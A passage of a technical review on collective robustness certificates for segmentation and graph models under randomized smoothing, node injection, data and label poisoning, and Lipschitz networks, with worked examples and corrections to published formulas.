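| 3 | 0.66 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 1.37 |

The noise never reaches σ_max, because the largest distance is 4 and the formula divides by 5.

The proof does not assume that the model is local. If an output depends on distant pixels, strong noise on them makes the votes less consistent, and the procedure certifies a smaller radius or abstains. A poor choice of noise therefore weakens the certificate without invalidating it.

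However, a grid describes locality only crudely. Two neighbouring pixels on opposite sides of a cell border get different noise, and each counts as one full cell away from the other. In the setting above, a pixel on a border is right next to pixels with noise of 0.32.

### A base certificate with weights

Noise that is stronger in some directions than in others is called anisotropic, and noise that is equal in all directions is isotropic. The certificate for anisotropic Gaussian noise follows from the one for ordinary Gaussian noise by a change of scale. If we divide every input value by its own noise level σ_d, the noise becomes the same everywhere, and the result of Cohen and colleagues applies to the rescaled image. A label with top-class probability p therefore stays the same as long as

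δ₁²/σ₁² + δ₂²/σ₂² + … < (Φ⁻¹(p))².

The perturbations that satisfy this condition form an ellipsoid that is longer in directions with stronger noise. *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) derives the same certificate differently, by proving that Φ⁻¹(p) can change by at most 1 when the input moves by a rescaled distance of 1.

ANCER certifies a single label and chooses the noise for each input to maximize the ellipsoid's volume. A large volume does not help much against an attacker with an ordinary ℓ2 budget, who can push in the ellipsoid's shortest direction. Eiras and colleagues note that the radius of the largest ball inside the ellipsoid is the smallest σ_d times Φ⁻¹(p). For a single label, strong noise on distant cells therefore adds nothing to the ℓ2 radius. It helps only when the attacker has many labels to change, because the labels' ellipsoids are short in different directions.

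Schuchardt and colleagues write every base certificate in one common form. Output n keeps its label if

Σ_d w_d · |δ_d|^p < η,

where the weight w_d measures how sensitive the output is to changes in input value d, η measures how robust it is overall, and the exponent p (here not a probability) matches the norm that limits the attacker. For Gaussian noise and the ℓ2 norm, the exponent is 2, w_d is 1/σ_d² and η is (Φ⁻¹(top-class probability))².

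### Two cells and one guaranteed label

Suppose an image has two cells, and we follow one output in each. The noise is 0.25 on an output's own cell and 1.0 on the other cell, and both outputs have a top-class probability of 0.95. Then Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645 and η is 2.706. The weights are 1/0.25² = 16 on the own cell and 1 on the other. If b₁ and b₂ are the sums of squared changes in the two cells, the base certificates hold while

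16b₁ + b₂ < 2.706 for the output in cell 1, and

b₁ + 16b₂ < 2.706 for the output in cell 2.

The smallest perturbation that breaks one certificate lies entirely in that output's own cell. It needs b₁ = 2.706/16 = 0.169, a norm of √0.169 = 0.41. To break both certificates, the attacker must violate both inequalities. Adding the reversed inequalities gives 17(b₁ + b₂) ≥ 5.411, so the total must be at least 0.318, a norm of 0.56.

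| ℓ2 budget | Naive count | Collective certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.41 | 2 | 2 |
| From 0.41 to 0.56 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 0.56 | 0 | 0 |

At a budget of 0.5, the attacker can break either certificate but not both, so at least one of the two labels is safe. Hiding the other cell completely, as a strictly local model does, would raise the upper limit only from 0.56 to 0.58, so noise of 1.0 gives nearly all the benefit of strict locality in this example.

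If ordinary smoothing, with noise of 0.343 on the whole image, also gave a top-class probability of 0.95, both labels would be safe up to 0.343 × 1.645 = 0.56, and localized smoothing would have no advantage. Localized smoothing helps only if the model predicts better under noise of 0.25 nearby and 1.0 far away than under 0.343 everywhere. This is why Schuchardt and colleagues judge it by the trade-off between prediction quality and robustness, not by the strength of the certificates alone.

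### The integer program and how to shrink it

The collective certificate generalises the calculation for two cells. With b_d for the squared change to input value d and ε for the ℓ2 budget, it is the solution of

minimise Σₙ tₙ

subject to

Σ_d w_d⁽ⁿ⁾ · b_d ≥ (1 − tₙ) · ηₙ for every output n,

Σ_d b_d ≤ ε²,

with every b_d at least 0 and every tₙ either 0 or 1. This is the 2021 program with graded weights in place of the yes-or-no receptive fields, and with a single constraint per output.

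Written out for an image, the program is still enormous. A Cityscapes image at half scale has 1,572,864 colour values and 524,288 pixels, so the program would have about 2.1 million variables. Schuchardt and colleagues reduce the number in two ways:

- **Grouping.** All colour values in a cell have the same noise and so the same weight. The program needs only the total change in each cell, because moving changes around within a cell makes no difference. All outputs in a cell also share their weights, which leaves η as the only difference between them.
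- **Binning.** The procedure sorts the values of η in each cell into a fixed number of bins and rounds each one down to the bottom of its bin. All outputs in a bin then share one variable t. Rounding down makes an output look slightly less robust than it is, so the bound remains valid.

Grouping does not weaken the certificate, and binning weakens it only slightly if there are many bins. The Cityscapes experiment used 24 cells with 2,048 bins each, which leaves 49,176 variables and 49,153 constraints.

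The LP relaxation can weaken the collective certificate much more than binning does. Suppose each cell in the two-cell example contains 1,000 outputs like the one above. At a budget of 0.5, the exact program guarantees 1,000 labels, because the attacker can break only one cell. The relaxed attacker breaks one cell completely and uses the remaining budget to break 57% of every certificate in the other, which leaves a bound of 430. With one output per cell, the relaxed value of 0.43 rounds up to the correct answer of 1, but 430 is already a whole number, so rounding does not improve it. Schuchardt and colleagues used the relaxation for all their results, so the exact program might have given stronger certificates.

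As on graphs, solving the relaxed program takes much less time than sampling. For an ordinary segmentation network on small photographs, drawing 153,600 noisy copies took 70.3 seconds per image and solving one program took 1.8 seconds. On Cityscapes, sampling took 1,204 seconds and solving one program took 2.78 seconds.

### A certificate for binary data from the mean and variance

Binary data need a different base certificate. The exact certificates for bit-flip noise group the noisy copies into regions by likelihood ratio, and their computation time grows exponentially with the number of noise levels. Because localized smoothing uses several levels at once, Schuchardt and colleagues derived the variance-constrained certificate, which takes time proportional to the size of the input.

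It smooths the base classifier's scores instead of its labels. For each output, the smoothed classifier returns the class with the highest average score over the noisy copies. Let μ be the average score of that class and ζ the variance of its score across copies. The proof looks for the function that does worst on the perturbed input while having a mean of at least μ and a variance of at most ζ on the clean one. The result is that the average score under attack is at least

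μ − √(ζ · (ρ − 1)),

where ρ measures how different the two clouds of noisy copies are. It is the average, over copies of the perturbed input, of the probability of drawing the copy from the perturbed input divided by the probability of drawing it from the clean one. ρ equals 1 when the inputs are identical and grows with every changed bit. The label is safe if the bound exceeds one half, which means that

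ρ < 1 + (μ − ½)²/ζ.

If the noise flips each bit independently, ρ is a product with one factor for each bit the attacker changes. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which gives the common form again. When the noise flips bit d with probability θ_d, the weights and the limit are

w_d = ln((1 − θ_d)²/θ_d + θ_d²/(1 − θ_d)) and η = ln(1 + (μ − ½)²/ζ).

For example, an average score of 0.9 with a variance of 0.01 gives η = ln 17 = 2.83. A bit that the noise flips with probability 0.2 has a weight of 1.18, and one that it flips with probability 0.4 has a weight of 0.154. The label therefore stays the same after any two changes to the lightly randomized bits or any 18 changes to the heavily randomized ones. A bit that the noise flips with probability 0.5 has a weight of 0, because the noise removes all its information.

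If the noise outside an output's receptive field flips every bit with probability 0.5, the weights there are zero and only changes inside the field count. Schuchardt and colleagues conclude that the 2021 certificate is a special case of the new one. Their proof assumes that the 2021 method also uses the variance-constrained certificate, so it doesn't cover that method with the exact base certificate of Bojchevski and colleagues, which can be tighter.

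### Two formulas to correct

The variance-constrained theorem in the main text of the 2022 paper is missing the square on μ − ½ that appears in the proof and the results for binary data in the appendix. This omission overstates the certified robustness. In the example above, it would raise η from 2.83 to 3.71, enough to certify a third change to the lightly randomized bits, although the bound on the average score would be 0.32 after that change.

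The other error appears in both the main text and the appendix, and it concerns uniform noise, which suits attackers with an ℓ1 budget (a limit on the sum of the absolute changes). The noise moves input value d by a random amount between −λ_d and λ_d. Schuchardt and colleagues give η = Φ⁻¹(p) for this noise, where p is the top-class probability, and attribute it to Eiras and colleagues. The result in *ANCER* uses the plain difference between the probabilities of the two most frequent classes, without Φ⁻¹. Replacing the runner-up's probability with its largest possible value, 1 − p, gives

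|δ₁|/λ₁ + |δ₂|/λ₂ + … < 2p − 1.

The case of a single changed value shows which formula is right. If the attacker shifts that value by δ, a fraction |δ|/(2λ) of the noisy copies falls outside the original range. The class's vote share p can drop by at most this fraction, so the class keeps its majority while p − |δ|/(2λ) > ½, which is the condition above.

For p = 0.95, the correct limit is 0.9 and the printed one is 1.645. A shift of 1.6λ would pass the printed test, but 80% of the noisy copies would then fall outside the noise range of the clean input, and the probability of the certified class could be as low as 0.15. At p above 0.977, the printed limit exceeds 2, so it allows shifts for which the noise ranges of the clean and perturbed inputs do not overlap, and the votes on the clean input give no guarantee for the perturbed one. The published experiments use Gaussian noise for images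 and bit flips for graphs, so this error does not affect their results.

### A strictly local network on photographs

The main image experiments used 100 validation photographs from Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday scenes, scaled to half size (166 by 250 pixels). The base classifier was a U-Net, and the certificates hold with probability 0.99 per image.

The researchers compared methods by mIoU and average certifiable radius, and looked for settings that were better on both. They computed the average radius with the formula in the previous section, but over ℓ2 budgets from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.05. An average of 0.25 in the image experiments is therefore a distance in colour values and can't be compared with the 351.73 deleted attributes in the 2021 graph experiments.

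They first tested whether locality helps at all, using a network they had made strictly local. For each of the image's four quadrants, the network sets everything outside the quadrant to zero and then labels the quadrant. With 153,600 noisy copies, localized smoothing reached the same mIoU as SegCertify and an average certifiable radius up to "22.4 p.p." larger, which presumably means 0.224, since the average is a radius.

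Here the better certificate needs no extra samples. Each quadrant's labels don't depend on the other three quadrants, so the same set of noisy copies can be used for all four. But masking also prevents the network from using the rest of the image as context when it labels a quadrant. The comparison does not show this loss because both methods ran on the masked network.

The test also included center smoothing, a 2021 method that bounds how far a whole output vector can move. It yields a collective certificate when distance is measured as the number of differing labels. It was worse than both SegCertify and localized smoothing on mIoU and average radius together. One disadvantage is that it can't be restricted to the correct labels, so its certified accuracy has to assume that every changed label had been correct.

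### An ordinary network and the cost of samples

The ordinary U-Net's receptive field covers the whole image. Schuchardt and colleagues smoothed it using the 3 by 5 grid with 10,240 copies per cell, and used 10,240 copies for SegCertify. Localized smoothing had the better trade-off between mIoU and average radius for all models with an mIoU above 35.3%. For example, SegCertify with σ = 0.1 had an mIoU of 46.3% and an average radius of 0.24, while localized smoothing with σ_min = 0.09 and σ_max = 0.2 had an mIoU 6.1 points higher and an average radius of 0.25.

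Part of that gain may come from training. The localized noise ranges from 0.09 in the pixel's own cell to 0.178, and is stronger than 0.1 in every other cell. Reducing the noise from 0.1 to 0.09 in one cell seems too small a change to explain six points of mIoU. The researchers trained a separate network for each noise setting. Each training step used 15 noisy versions of every image for a localized network, one for each cell, but only one version for the isotropic network.

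The linear program mattered more for large budgets. With σ_min = 0.15 and σ_max = 1.0, counting the base certificates one by one certified nothing beyond a budget of 0.45 and did worse than SegCertify with σ = 0.2. Using the same votes, the linear program raised the largest certified budget to 1.15 and outperformed SegCertify.

The limit of 0.45 follows from the weakest noise, σ = 0.15, and the number of copies. If all 10,240 copies agree, the lower bound on the top-class probability is about 0.9985 after Bonferroni's correction for 41,500 pixels. Multiplying Φ⁻¹(0.9985), about 2.97, by 0.15 gives 0.45. The same calculation for σ = 0.2 gives 0.59. Localized smoothing therefore has a smaller maximum certified radius for each pixel, and gains only because the attacker can't reach all the pixels at once.

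The comparison so far counts copies per pixel, but the amount of computation depends on the number of network runs. Each of the 15 cells needs its own noisy copies, so localized smoothing used 15 × 10,240 = 153,600 runs, while SegCertify used 10,240. When SegCertify was also given 153,600 runs, it had the better trade-off almost everywhere. Localized smoothing was better only for models with an mIoU between 52.4% and 57.8% or above 60.8%. The larger sample raises the highest possible value of Φ⁻¹(p) from 2.97 to 3.72, which increases SegCertify's largest radius by a quarter.

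The image results also use the flawed Holm-style confidence bounds, and correcting them could matter where the two methods are nearly equal.

On Cityscapes, localized smoothing gave better results than SegCertify only for models too inaccurate to deploy. Schuchardt and colleagues tested DeepLabV3 on 50 images with a grid of 4 by 6 cells. Even with 153,600 noisy copies per cell, and so 24 times as many runs as SegCertify, localized smoothing did better only for models with an mIoU below 0.21. With the same total number of runs, the limit fell to 0.11.

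They offer three possible explanations. The first is that, to save computation, they trained these networks on isotropic noise of σ_min instead of the localized noise used for certification. The distance between grid cells may also be a poor guide to which parts of the image DeepLabV3 uses. Or the network may be less local than a U-Net, because its spread-out filters cover a wider area. The experiment can't tell which of these explanations are correct.

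A user can always choose a grid of one cell, which makes the noise the same everywhere. All the weights are then equal, and the program returns the naive count, which matches SegCertify with Bonferroni's correction. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore describe their method as never weaker than SegCertify. This is true of the best grid, but the user has to choose a grid before drawing the copies and may pick a worse one. Anyone who tries several grids on an image and reports the best result has to divide the error rate α among them.

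### Results on graphs

The graph experiments used APPNP, for which the 2021 certificate gives only the naive count. The attacker could add or delete node attributes but not edges.

A clustering algorithm divided the nodes of Citeseer into five clusters. For each cluster, the researchers ranked all clusters by the number of edges connecting them to it. The noise deleted attributes with a low probability in the cluster with the most connections and with a probability of up to 0.95 in the one with the fewest. It added attributes with probability 0.01 everywhere, which kept the data sparse. Localized smoothing used 100,000 copies per cluster, while the baseline, the sparsity-aware certificate of Bojchevski and colleagues, used all 500,000 for every node.

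Localized smoothing achieved higher accuracy and a larger average radius than the baseline, despite using a fifth as many copies per node. For deleted attributes, its average radius was up to three times as large. Its most accurate model was about 7 percentage points more accurate than the best isotropic model. Schuchardt and colleagues suggest that deleting attributes from distant nodes acts as a kind of regularisation, while weaker noise nearby preserves the attributes that matter.

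Since the baseline used a different base certificate, they repeated the test with variance-constrained certificates for both methods. The 7-point gap in accuracy remained, so the localized noise caused it. But even with isotropic noise, the variance-constrained certificate outperformed the sparsity-aware one for deletions, so some of the gain in radius in the original comparison came from the change of certificate.

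The advantage was less consistent in other settings:

| Setting | Deleted attributes | Added attributes |
|---|---|---|
| APPNP on Citeseer | average radius up to three times as large, accuracy about 7 points higher | small gain |
| Graph convolutional network with six layers, Citeseer | average radius at least 50% larger for some models, accuracy up to 4 points higher | some isotropic models more robust |
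| APPNP on Cora-ML | average radius at least 50% larger, at a cost of 8.6 points of accuracy, or 20% larger at a cost of 2.8 points | weak certificates |

The weak results for additions come mostly from the base certificate. When the noise deletes attributes with probability 0.75 and adds them with probability 0.01, a deleted attribute has a weight of 0.27 and an added one a weight of 1.92, so one addition uses up as much of η as about seven deletions. Raising the probability of random additions to 10% or 20% would lower the weight of an addition, but it would also obscure the real attributes with false ones. For additions on the six-layer network, the average radius of the variance-constrained base certificates was at least 50% smaller than the largest average radius of the sparsity-aware certificate, and the linear program could not make up the difference.

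The method worked better on graphs than on images, probably because the samples are split among five clusters instead of 15 or 24 grid cells, and because edges indicate what a prediction depends on better than grid distance does. Schuchardt and colleagues suggest reducing the computation for images by sampling more efficiently or by finding base certificates for anisotropic noise that need no sampling.

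### Different kinds of noise in one input

Localized smoothing varies the strength of the noise across an input but uses only one kind of noise. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) add Gaussian noise to an image and randomly change words in an accompanying text. The attacker may change up to d words and also perturb the image by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε.

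Separate certificates for the image and the text do not cover an attacker who changes both. Suppose the noise hides a certain word in 80% of the copies, the image has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the top-class probability is 0.95. If the attacker replaces only the word, the label keeps a probability of at least 0.75. If the attacker changes only the image, the label is certified up to a distance of 1.645σ. Replacing the word and moving the image by 1.5σ are each within their own certificate, but together they can reduce the probability to 0.8 × Φ(1.534 − 1.5), or about 0.41. With the word replaced, the certified image radius is only 1.22σ.

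The 1.534 is Φ⁻¹(0.9375). In the worst case, the classifier is right on all the copies that show the original word, which are 20% of the copies. The remaining 0.75 of the 0.95 must come from the copies that hide the word, so the classifier is right on 0.75/0.8 = 0.9375 of those.

Delattre and colleagues solve the general problem with one cut-off on the combined likelihood ratio of the text and the image. For a purely discrete input, many noisy copies can have the same ratio, so the cut-off may have to split a group of tied copies. Adding continuous noise removes the ties, and a one-dimensional search finds the cut-off. They tested the certificate on tables with mixed data types and on safety filters for image-text pairs whose parts are harmless separately but harmful together.

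This certificate covers a single decision, but in principle it could serve as a base certificate for models with many outputs, such as graph networks whose nodes have both binary and real-valued features. Its certified region is not defined by a single limit on a weighted sum, so the program would need several constraints per output, as in the 2021 version, which uses Pareto fronts.

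## Collective certificates for injected nodes and poisoned training data

The attackers so far have edited an existing input to a fixed model. The one-perturbation argument also applies to attackers who add new nodes to a graph, such as fake accounts on a shopping site. It applies to attackers who tamper with the training data too, because every later prediction then comes from the same damaged model.

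### Injected nodes and random node deletion

Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, consider an attacker who adds up to ρ nodes with arbitrary features and connects each to at most d others. This attacker needs no access to existing accounts. The limit on edges is realistic because a new node with many edges is easy to spot. Many published attacks keep to the graph's average number of edges per node, and some add a single node with a single edge.

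Injected nodes do harm only through their edges, so the sparsity-aware certificate for single nodes can in principle cover this attack. The user adds ρ unconnected nodes to the clean graph, which changes no other prediction in almost all graph models, and then certifies ρ·d added edges. But the certificate can hold only if the noise deletes all the added edges in more than half of the copies. If the noise deletes each edge with probability 0.9, all five edges of one injected node disappear in 59% of the copies, but all 50 edges of ten such nodes disappear in only 0.5%.

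Node-aware bi-smoothing randomly deletes nodes as well as edges. Deleting an injected node removes all its edges at once. If the noise deletes each node with probability 0.9 and no further edges, all 50 edges of the ten injected nodes disappear in about 66% of the copies.

Part of this improvement comes from heavier noise. A real edge now survives only if both of its end nodes do, which happens in 1% of the copies. Deleting edges alone with probability 0.99 would leave equally few real edges and would remove all 50 added edges in 61% of the copies. Node deletion has a clear advantage only when the attacker concentrates the edges. If all 50 belong to one injected node, node deletion removes them in 90% of the copies, compared with 61% for edge deletion.

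Lai and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 35% against ten injected nodes of up to five edges each, and 55% for a variant that ignores predictions for nodes the noise has isolated. The sparsity-aware certificate and a method adapted from bagging both gave 0%. The guarantee is probabilistic because it relies on votes from sampled noisy copies of the graph. It also extends to poisoning if the user treats training and prediction as one procedure, but then the user must train another model for each copy.

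### Letting the attacker choose the edges

This certificate considers one node at a time, so it assumes the attacker can place all injected nodes around that node. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, from an overlapping team, uses the same noise and adds a collective optimization problem for two-layer graph networks.

As in message-interception smoothing, the proof counts a vote as lost whenever a message from an injected node reaches the target. Let s be the probability that the noise spares a given edge and the node that sends a message along it. If n₁ injected nodes link directly to target v, and n₂ paths of two steps lead to v from injected nodes, a message gets through with probability at most

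1 − (1 − s)^(n₁) · (1 − s²)^(n₂).

Node v loses its certificate when this bound reaches half of c_v, the gap between the probabilities of its two most frequent classes. Taking logarithms turns the condition into a weighted sum:

n₁ · a₁ + n₂ · a₂ ≥ −ln(1 − c_v/2), with a₁ = −ln(1 − s) and a₂ = −ln(1 − s²).

The program looks for the edges that make this condition true for as many targets as possible, with at most d edges per injected node. All other targets keep their labels.

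The 2021 collective certificate returns only the naive count when the attacker can place edges anywhere, because it fixes the receptive fields before the attack. The node-injection certificate instead treats the edges as variables in its optimization program. An injected node counts against a target only if the attacker uses edges to build a path to it, and those edges are then unavailable elsewhere. This certificate does not cover new edges between existing nodes.

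Making the edges variable also makes the program harder to solve. A path from an injected node through an existing neighbour to the target contains one unknown edge and one known edge, so it adds a linear term. A path through a second injected node contains two unknown edges, so it adds a product of two variables. The constraints are therefore quadratic, and the problem is NP-hard, meaning no efficient general method for solving it is known.

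The standard method replaces each product x·y of binary variables with a new variable q and the constraints q ≤ x, q ≤ y and x + y − q ≤ 1, which force q to equal the product as long as x and y are 0 or 1. With 140 injected nodes and 100 targets, this adds about two million variables. Because all injected nodes are equally harmful, only the number of other injected nodes that link to a given one matters. The improved version uses that count as a single variable, which reduces the number of products to 14,000.

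Both versions then use an LP relaxation, which also loosens the products. For example, when x = y = ½, q can be ½ although xy is ¼.

### Results on Citeseer

The tests used 100 randomly chosen target nodes that the model labelled correctly, with 100,000 noisy copies and α = 0.01. Each injected node could have up to four edges on Citeseer and six on Cora-ML. The table gives the certified ratio on Citeseer when the noise deletes edges with probability 0.9 and nodes with probability 0.8.

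| Injected nodes | Certified one by one | Collective, standard relaxation | Collective, improved relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| 50 | 0% | 92.0% | 93.0% |
| 100 | 0% | 82.0% | 86.2% |
| 140 | 0% | 73.0% | 81.2% |

The paper describes 140 nodes as 5% of the graph, which is true of Cora-ML, but they make up 6.6% of Citeseer. Solving the improved program took about a minute.

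The node-by-node column drops from 100% to 0% because the noise level limits how many injected nodes can be certified against. This noise removes all four edges of an injected node in about 98.4% of the copies. For 45 injected nodes, the probability that it removes all their edges is 0.984⁴⁵, which is just below one half, so no node can be certified even if every vote agrees.

The collective result follows from the attacker's limited edge budget. A message from a direct injected neighbour gets through in at most 2% of the copies, so a target with a gap c_v of 0.9 loses its certificate only after 30 such links. The attacker has 140 × 4 = 560 edges, enough to remove the certificates of 18 targets. The relaxed program gave an average of 18.8 lost certificates.

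The 81.2% therefore depends on the number of targets. With only ten targets, the same 560 edges could break all of them. When the researchers instead certified all test nodes, more than 1,500, certified accuracy fell only slightly as the number of injected nodes grew.

This noise also affects real neighbours. Each neighbour's messages reach a node in at most 2% of the copies, so in most copies the base classifier labels the node from its own features. The researchers discarded settings in which the smoothed model was less accurate than a network that ignores the graph.

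For small attacks, the relaxation can make the collective certificate weaker than certifying nodes one by one, as in the first row of the table. Both methods use the same votes, so a user can take the better result.

The appendix divides α by the number of classes but not by the number of targets. A joint guarantee for 100 nodes needs both corrections. With 100,000 copies, adding the correction for targets would lower the bounds only slightly.

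### One poisoned training set for every prediction

*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies the collective argument to bagging, which trains many models on different subsets of the training data and returns the class with the most votes.

The certificate assumes that a single changed example gives the attacker full control of every model whose subset contains it. If a controlled model voted for the winning class, switching its vote to a rival narrows the lead over that rival by two votes. If it voted for a third class, the switch narrows the lead by one. The collective program chooses up to r training examples to change as many test predictions as possible, and the remaining predictions are safe. Chen and colleagues show that the result is tight if only the subsets and the votes are known.

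Solving the exact program is NP-hard. Splitting the test set into blocks, solving the program for each block and adding up the losses takes less time. The bound remains valid because letting the attacker choose a different poisoned training set for each block can only increase the total loss. With one input per block, the result is the same as certifying each input separately and counting the certified predictions.

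Random subsampling puts some training examples in many subsets by chance, and an attacker would target those. Hash bagging instead assigns examples with a hash function, which limits the number of subsets each one appears in. In the simplest version, the subsets don't overlap, so inserting or deleting an example affects one subset. Modifying an example affects at most two, because its hash value may change.

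If each example influences at most Γ of G models, the attacker needs more than G/(2Γ) examples to control a majority. Chen and colleagues print this bound with the size of the training set in place of G, which would greatly overstate the protection. With 100 models and Γ = 1, 51 examples are enough to control a majority, even if the training set has 50,000.

The guarantee is deterministic because it involves no sampling error, but it holds only if rerunning the subsampling and training on the same data gives exactly the same models.

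### A worked case with five shards

Subsets that don't overlap are called shards. A prediction is safe against k inserted or deleted training examples if the winning class leads by at least 2k + 1 votes. In this example, five shards vote between two classes on six test inputs.

| Test input | Shards that vote for the winner | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 1 |
| 2 | B, C, D | 1 |
| 3 | C, D, E | 1 |
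| 4 | D, E, A | 1 |
| 5 | E, A, B | 1 |
| 6 | all five | 5 |

Suppose the attacker can insert one training example. Only input 6 has a lead of at least three votes, so the naive count is 1. But each shard is on the winning side for only three of the first five inputs. An attacker who controls shard A can change the predictions for inputs 1, 4 and 5, but not for inputs 2, 3 and 6. Controlling any other shard also changes at most three predictions, so the collective certificate is 3.

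With two inserted examples, the attacker can control shards A and C and change the first five predictions, so the collective certificate falls to the naive count of 1. Splitting the inputs into blocks 1–3 and 4–6 also loses the benefit, even with one inserted example, because the attacker can then choose C for the first block and A for the second.

The gain comes from different shards being on the winning side for different predictions. If the same three shards decided every close vote, one example would change all of those predictions at once.

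### Partition ensembles of language models

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* adapts the program to language models that vote on each token, which is a word or part of a word. Each token's certificate assumes that the earlier tokens are unchanged, so the robustness of a passage is that of its least robust token.

The main experiment split a public dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers into 20 shards, trained one model on each, and certified batches of 100 prompts. The table gives results for Gemma2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. Each figure is the share of prompts whose first token provably stays the same.

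| Changed training examples | Certified one by one | Collective | One by one, with a run-off vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.3% | 88.4% | 100% |
| 3 | 66.2% | 72.9% | 98.9% |
| 5 | 45.2% | 54.4% | 90.6% |
| 7 | 26.8% | 31.6% | 72.5% |
| 9 | 9.6% | 9.4% | 42.4% |

The collective certificate helps most at medium budgets. With nine examples, the attacker controls nearly half the votes, and only unanimous predictions survive the individual test. An exact collective program can't certify fewer predictions than the individual test does on the same votes, so the 9.4% probably reflects a difference between runs. Adding a run-off to the voting rule helped much more than certifying the prompts collectively.

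The paper also certifies that an attacker can't force one particular harmful token. With nine changed examples, its collective version raises the certified share for Gemma2-2B from 26.2% to 95.5%. But in the program as printed, changing the vote of any shard that doesn't already vote for the harmful token takes more than the attacker's whole budget, so the attacker could never gain a vote. Unless the code differs from the text, the 95.5% isn't a valid guarantee.

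These ensembles are also slow to run. In another experiment, an ensemble with 500 shards took 150 seconds to produce one answer on a single graphics card, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) divides the edges of the training graph among subgraphs, as AGNNCert does, and trains one classifier on each. In this version, changing a node counts as changing all of its edges. The guarantee is deterministic and covers changes to edges, nodes and features together. It applies to one prediction at a time, although the votes could in principle be used in a collective program like the one for bagging.

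### Exact certificates against flipped labels

Vote-based certificates assume the worst-case vote from every model the attacker can affect. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) instead calculate what training would produce. They consider an attacker who can flip a share of the training labels but can't change features or edges.

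The calculation is possible because an infinitely wide neural network, trained with a suitable loss, makes the same predictions as a support vector machine. This is an older type of classifier whose training is a convex optimisation problem. The certificate has three steps:

1. Exact conditions for an optimal solution replace the training process, so choosing the flips and training on them become a single optimisation problem.
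2. Extra variables and linear constraints replace every product of variables, without any approximation. Some products contain a training label, which can take only two values. The others have to equal zero, and a yes-or-no variable for each decides which factor is zero.
3. One yes-or-no variable per test node records whether its prediction changes, and the program maximises their sum.

The result is the true worst case, not a lower bound on robustness. The guarantee is deterministic for the infinitely wide network and holds with high probability over the random initial weights for a real network that is wide enough.

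The researchers certified eight architectures on small problems, most with two classes and 20 labelled nodes, where a 5% budget allows one flipped label. On the two largest classes of Cora-ML, the certified ratio of a standard graph convolutional network was 86.4% for one flip, 55.6% for two and 46.8% for three.

At a budget of 20%, certifying the test nodes one by one guaranteed 0% of the predictions for every graph network, while the collective certificate guaranteed more than 40% for all the networks shown.

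The certified ratio also almost stopped falling between budgets of about 15% and 30%. For two of the architectures, raising the budget from 5% to 10% lowered the ratio by more than 25 percentage points, but raising it from 20% to 25% lowered it by only 0.8. Most architectures had such a plateau on at least some datasets. Making the graph denser could produce a plateau, but a network that ignores the graph also showed signs of one, so graph structure alone can't explain the plateaus.

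Sabanayagam and colleagues leave the cause open. A few flips may be enough to make the network put nearly every node into one class. Nodes already in that class would keep their predicted labels, and changing those too would require reversing what the network learns about both classes. In a balanced problem, this would leave the ratio just under one half. The standard network had ratios between 42% and 48% at a 15% budget on three datasets, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

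The network that ignores the graph was the least robust for small budgets. On Cora-ML, it was about 20 points below the graph convolutional network after one label flip. Ignoring the graph protects against injected nodes at test time, but using it helps against false labels, probably because each node's prediction then uses more than its own features. The ranking of the graph networks changed between datasets, and many of the differences were smaller than the variation between random seeds.

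The program becomes very slow as the number of labels grows. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) describes it as practical only for a few hundred training examples. The paper gives a faster exact method that works under certain conditions, and uses it to calculate how many label flips each shard of an ensemble withstands.

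Suppose three shards agree on a prediction, and changing their votes takes 4, 6 and 7 label flips. The usual certificate assumes that one flip is enough to change any shard's vote, so it allows for two flips overturning the majority. Overturning it actually takes at least 4 + 6 = 10. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, an ensemble of 10 shards certified by counting the flips each shard takes withstood up to 26.5% more flips in the median than 1,000 shards under the usual certificate. This result covers one prediction at a time, and nobody seems to have used these per-shard counts in a collective program for label flips.

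## Other certificates for segmentation: Lipschitz networks, conformal inference and masking

The image certificates so far all rely on randomized smoothing. Lipschitz networks, conformal inference and masking are alternatives. Each covers a different kind of attacker, and one gives no guarantee against a deliberate attack.

### Networks that limit how far their scores can move

A function F is L-Lipschitz if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input:

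‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂ for all x and δ.

A network is a chain of layers, and its Lipschitz constant L is at most the product of the layers' constants. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), explains that most standard networks have a Lipschitz constant, but that this product is usually too large to be useful for an ordinarily trained network. A Lipschitz network is therefore trained with each layer's constant held to at most 1, which keeps the whole network's constant at most 1 too. For a linear layer, the constraint means that the weight matrix may not stretch any input. ReLU units already meet it.

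The certificate for one label uses the margin m, the gap between the two highest class scores. To change the label, an attacker has to close this gap. The smallest output change that does so lowers the top score by m/2 and raises the runner-up by m/2, a distance of m/√2. The input must move at least as far, so the label is safe against any perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below m/√2. The certificate takes one run of the network and holds with certainty.

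*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, from December 2025, applies the idea to a version of DeepLabV3 with constrained layers. It excludes transformers, because standard attention layers have no Lipschitz constant.

### One output budget for all pixels

The segmentation network is 1-Lipschitz as a map from the whole image to the scores of all pixels taken together. A perturbation of norm ε can therefore move the full list of scores by at most ε. Each pixel has its own scores, so the squared movements at different pixels add up. Flipping a pixel with margin m uses at least m²/2 of the squared budget, and an attacker can flip a set of pixels only if

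Σ mᵢ²/2 ≤ ε²,

where the sum runs over the flipped pixels.

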